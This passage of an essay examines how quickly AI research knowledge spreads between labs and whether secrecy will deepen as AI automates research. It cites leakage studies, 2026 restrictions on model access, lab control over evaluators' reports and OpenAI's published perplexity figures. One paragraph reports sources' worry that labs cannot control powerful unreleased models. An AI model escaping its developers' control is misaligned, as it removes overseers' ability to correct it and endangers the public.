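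Mansfield's results are an imperfect guide to AI. He measured when rivals had the information, which can be long before they have a competing product. The firms also had to report what their rivals knew, which they couldn't observe directly. And an equal delay is probably a bigger setback for an AI lab than for most manufacturers, because AI techniques improve so quickly.

Other methods give much longer delays. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, used citations to trace the spread of ideas through the American economy. The most common delay between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. A citation appears only after another firm has read the work, done its own research and published the result, which is much later than the event Mansfield's survey recorded. The difference between the two citation figures is more useful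 here. The same companies' science spread about 50% faster than their technology, as one would expect if publishing speeds up diffusion.

### Secrecy when AI does the research

Buck expects employees' information advantage to shrink in the short term and then perhaps grow much larger if AI systems take over most research. A lab that pulled ahead this way would be under less pressure to release its models, and gossip might stop. Products such as coding agents already reveal less than a plain chatbot, because users can't be sure what the underlying model is doing. The same delay would also matter more, because if research ran three times as fast, 2.5 months of private information would contain as much progress as 7.5 months does now.

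Several events in 2026 fit this forecast. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that labs' best models might no longer be as public as people were used to. He gave four reasons, which were limited compute, economics, safety and competitive advantage, according to iPress.ua's *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. In November, more than two dozen sources told Axios about far stronger unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, and about debates over whether to keep new ones for internal use only, according to Інше ТВ's *Біда. Розробники ШІ вже не знають, як його контролювати* (2026). The sources worried mainly that the labs couldn't control these models, so the growing secrecy may have more to do with safety than with competition.

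Labs also want control over what outside safety evaluators publish. According to РБК-Украина's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, a Russian-language summary of a Reuters report from October, Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports, and OpenAI usually removes confidential information. Both worry that evaluators could pass technical secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators from working for several competing labs at once, which would close one possible route for secrets to spread. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter demanding that such evaluations be fully independent.

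The best evidence against ever-deeper secrecy is a post from 22 November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He published internal measurements of how well OpenAI's pretrained models predict text they haven't seen. The measure, log-perplexity, is

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln q(wᵢ),

where N is the number of tokens in the test text and q(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and lower is better. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of e^−0.99 = 37% and e^−0.91 = 40% for the correct token. A later model at about 0.76, or 47%, began solving long-standing mathematical problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

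Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that labs usually treat such pretraining metrics as trade secrets and that no comparable figures are available from other labs. Pachocki acknowledged that the numbers would help competitors see where OpenAI stands, but thought shared safety limits were more urgent. At most, the curve is a new kind of public sign that something has improved, since competitors can't identify the technique from it. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and has improved greatly since GPT-5.3. A rival whose own curve is still flat now knows that better pretraining is possible, although differences in test data and tokenization make the scores hard to compare.

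Laws may also force some disclosure. Buck cites California's SB 53, which requires developers to report to a state office every three months on risks from models they use internally. These reports could reveal that a powerful unreleased model exists, but a lab has no obvious reason to include how it trained the model.

It is too early to test the forecast, because AI doesn't yet do most of the research. OpenAI attributes the rapid improvement in its 2026 scores mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Pachocki thinks a flood of fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive "as soon as 2027", partly because researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years. If he is right about the simple ideas, rivals' AI systems may find many of them independently, so a lab would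 gain little by keeping them secret. Secrecy would help the leading lab more if finding them required a model or an amount of compute that only it had.
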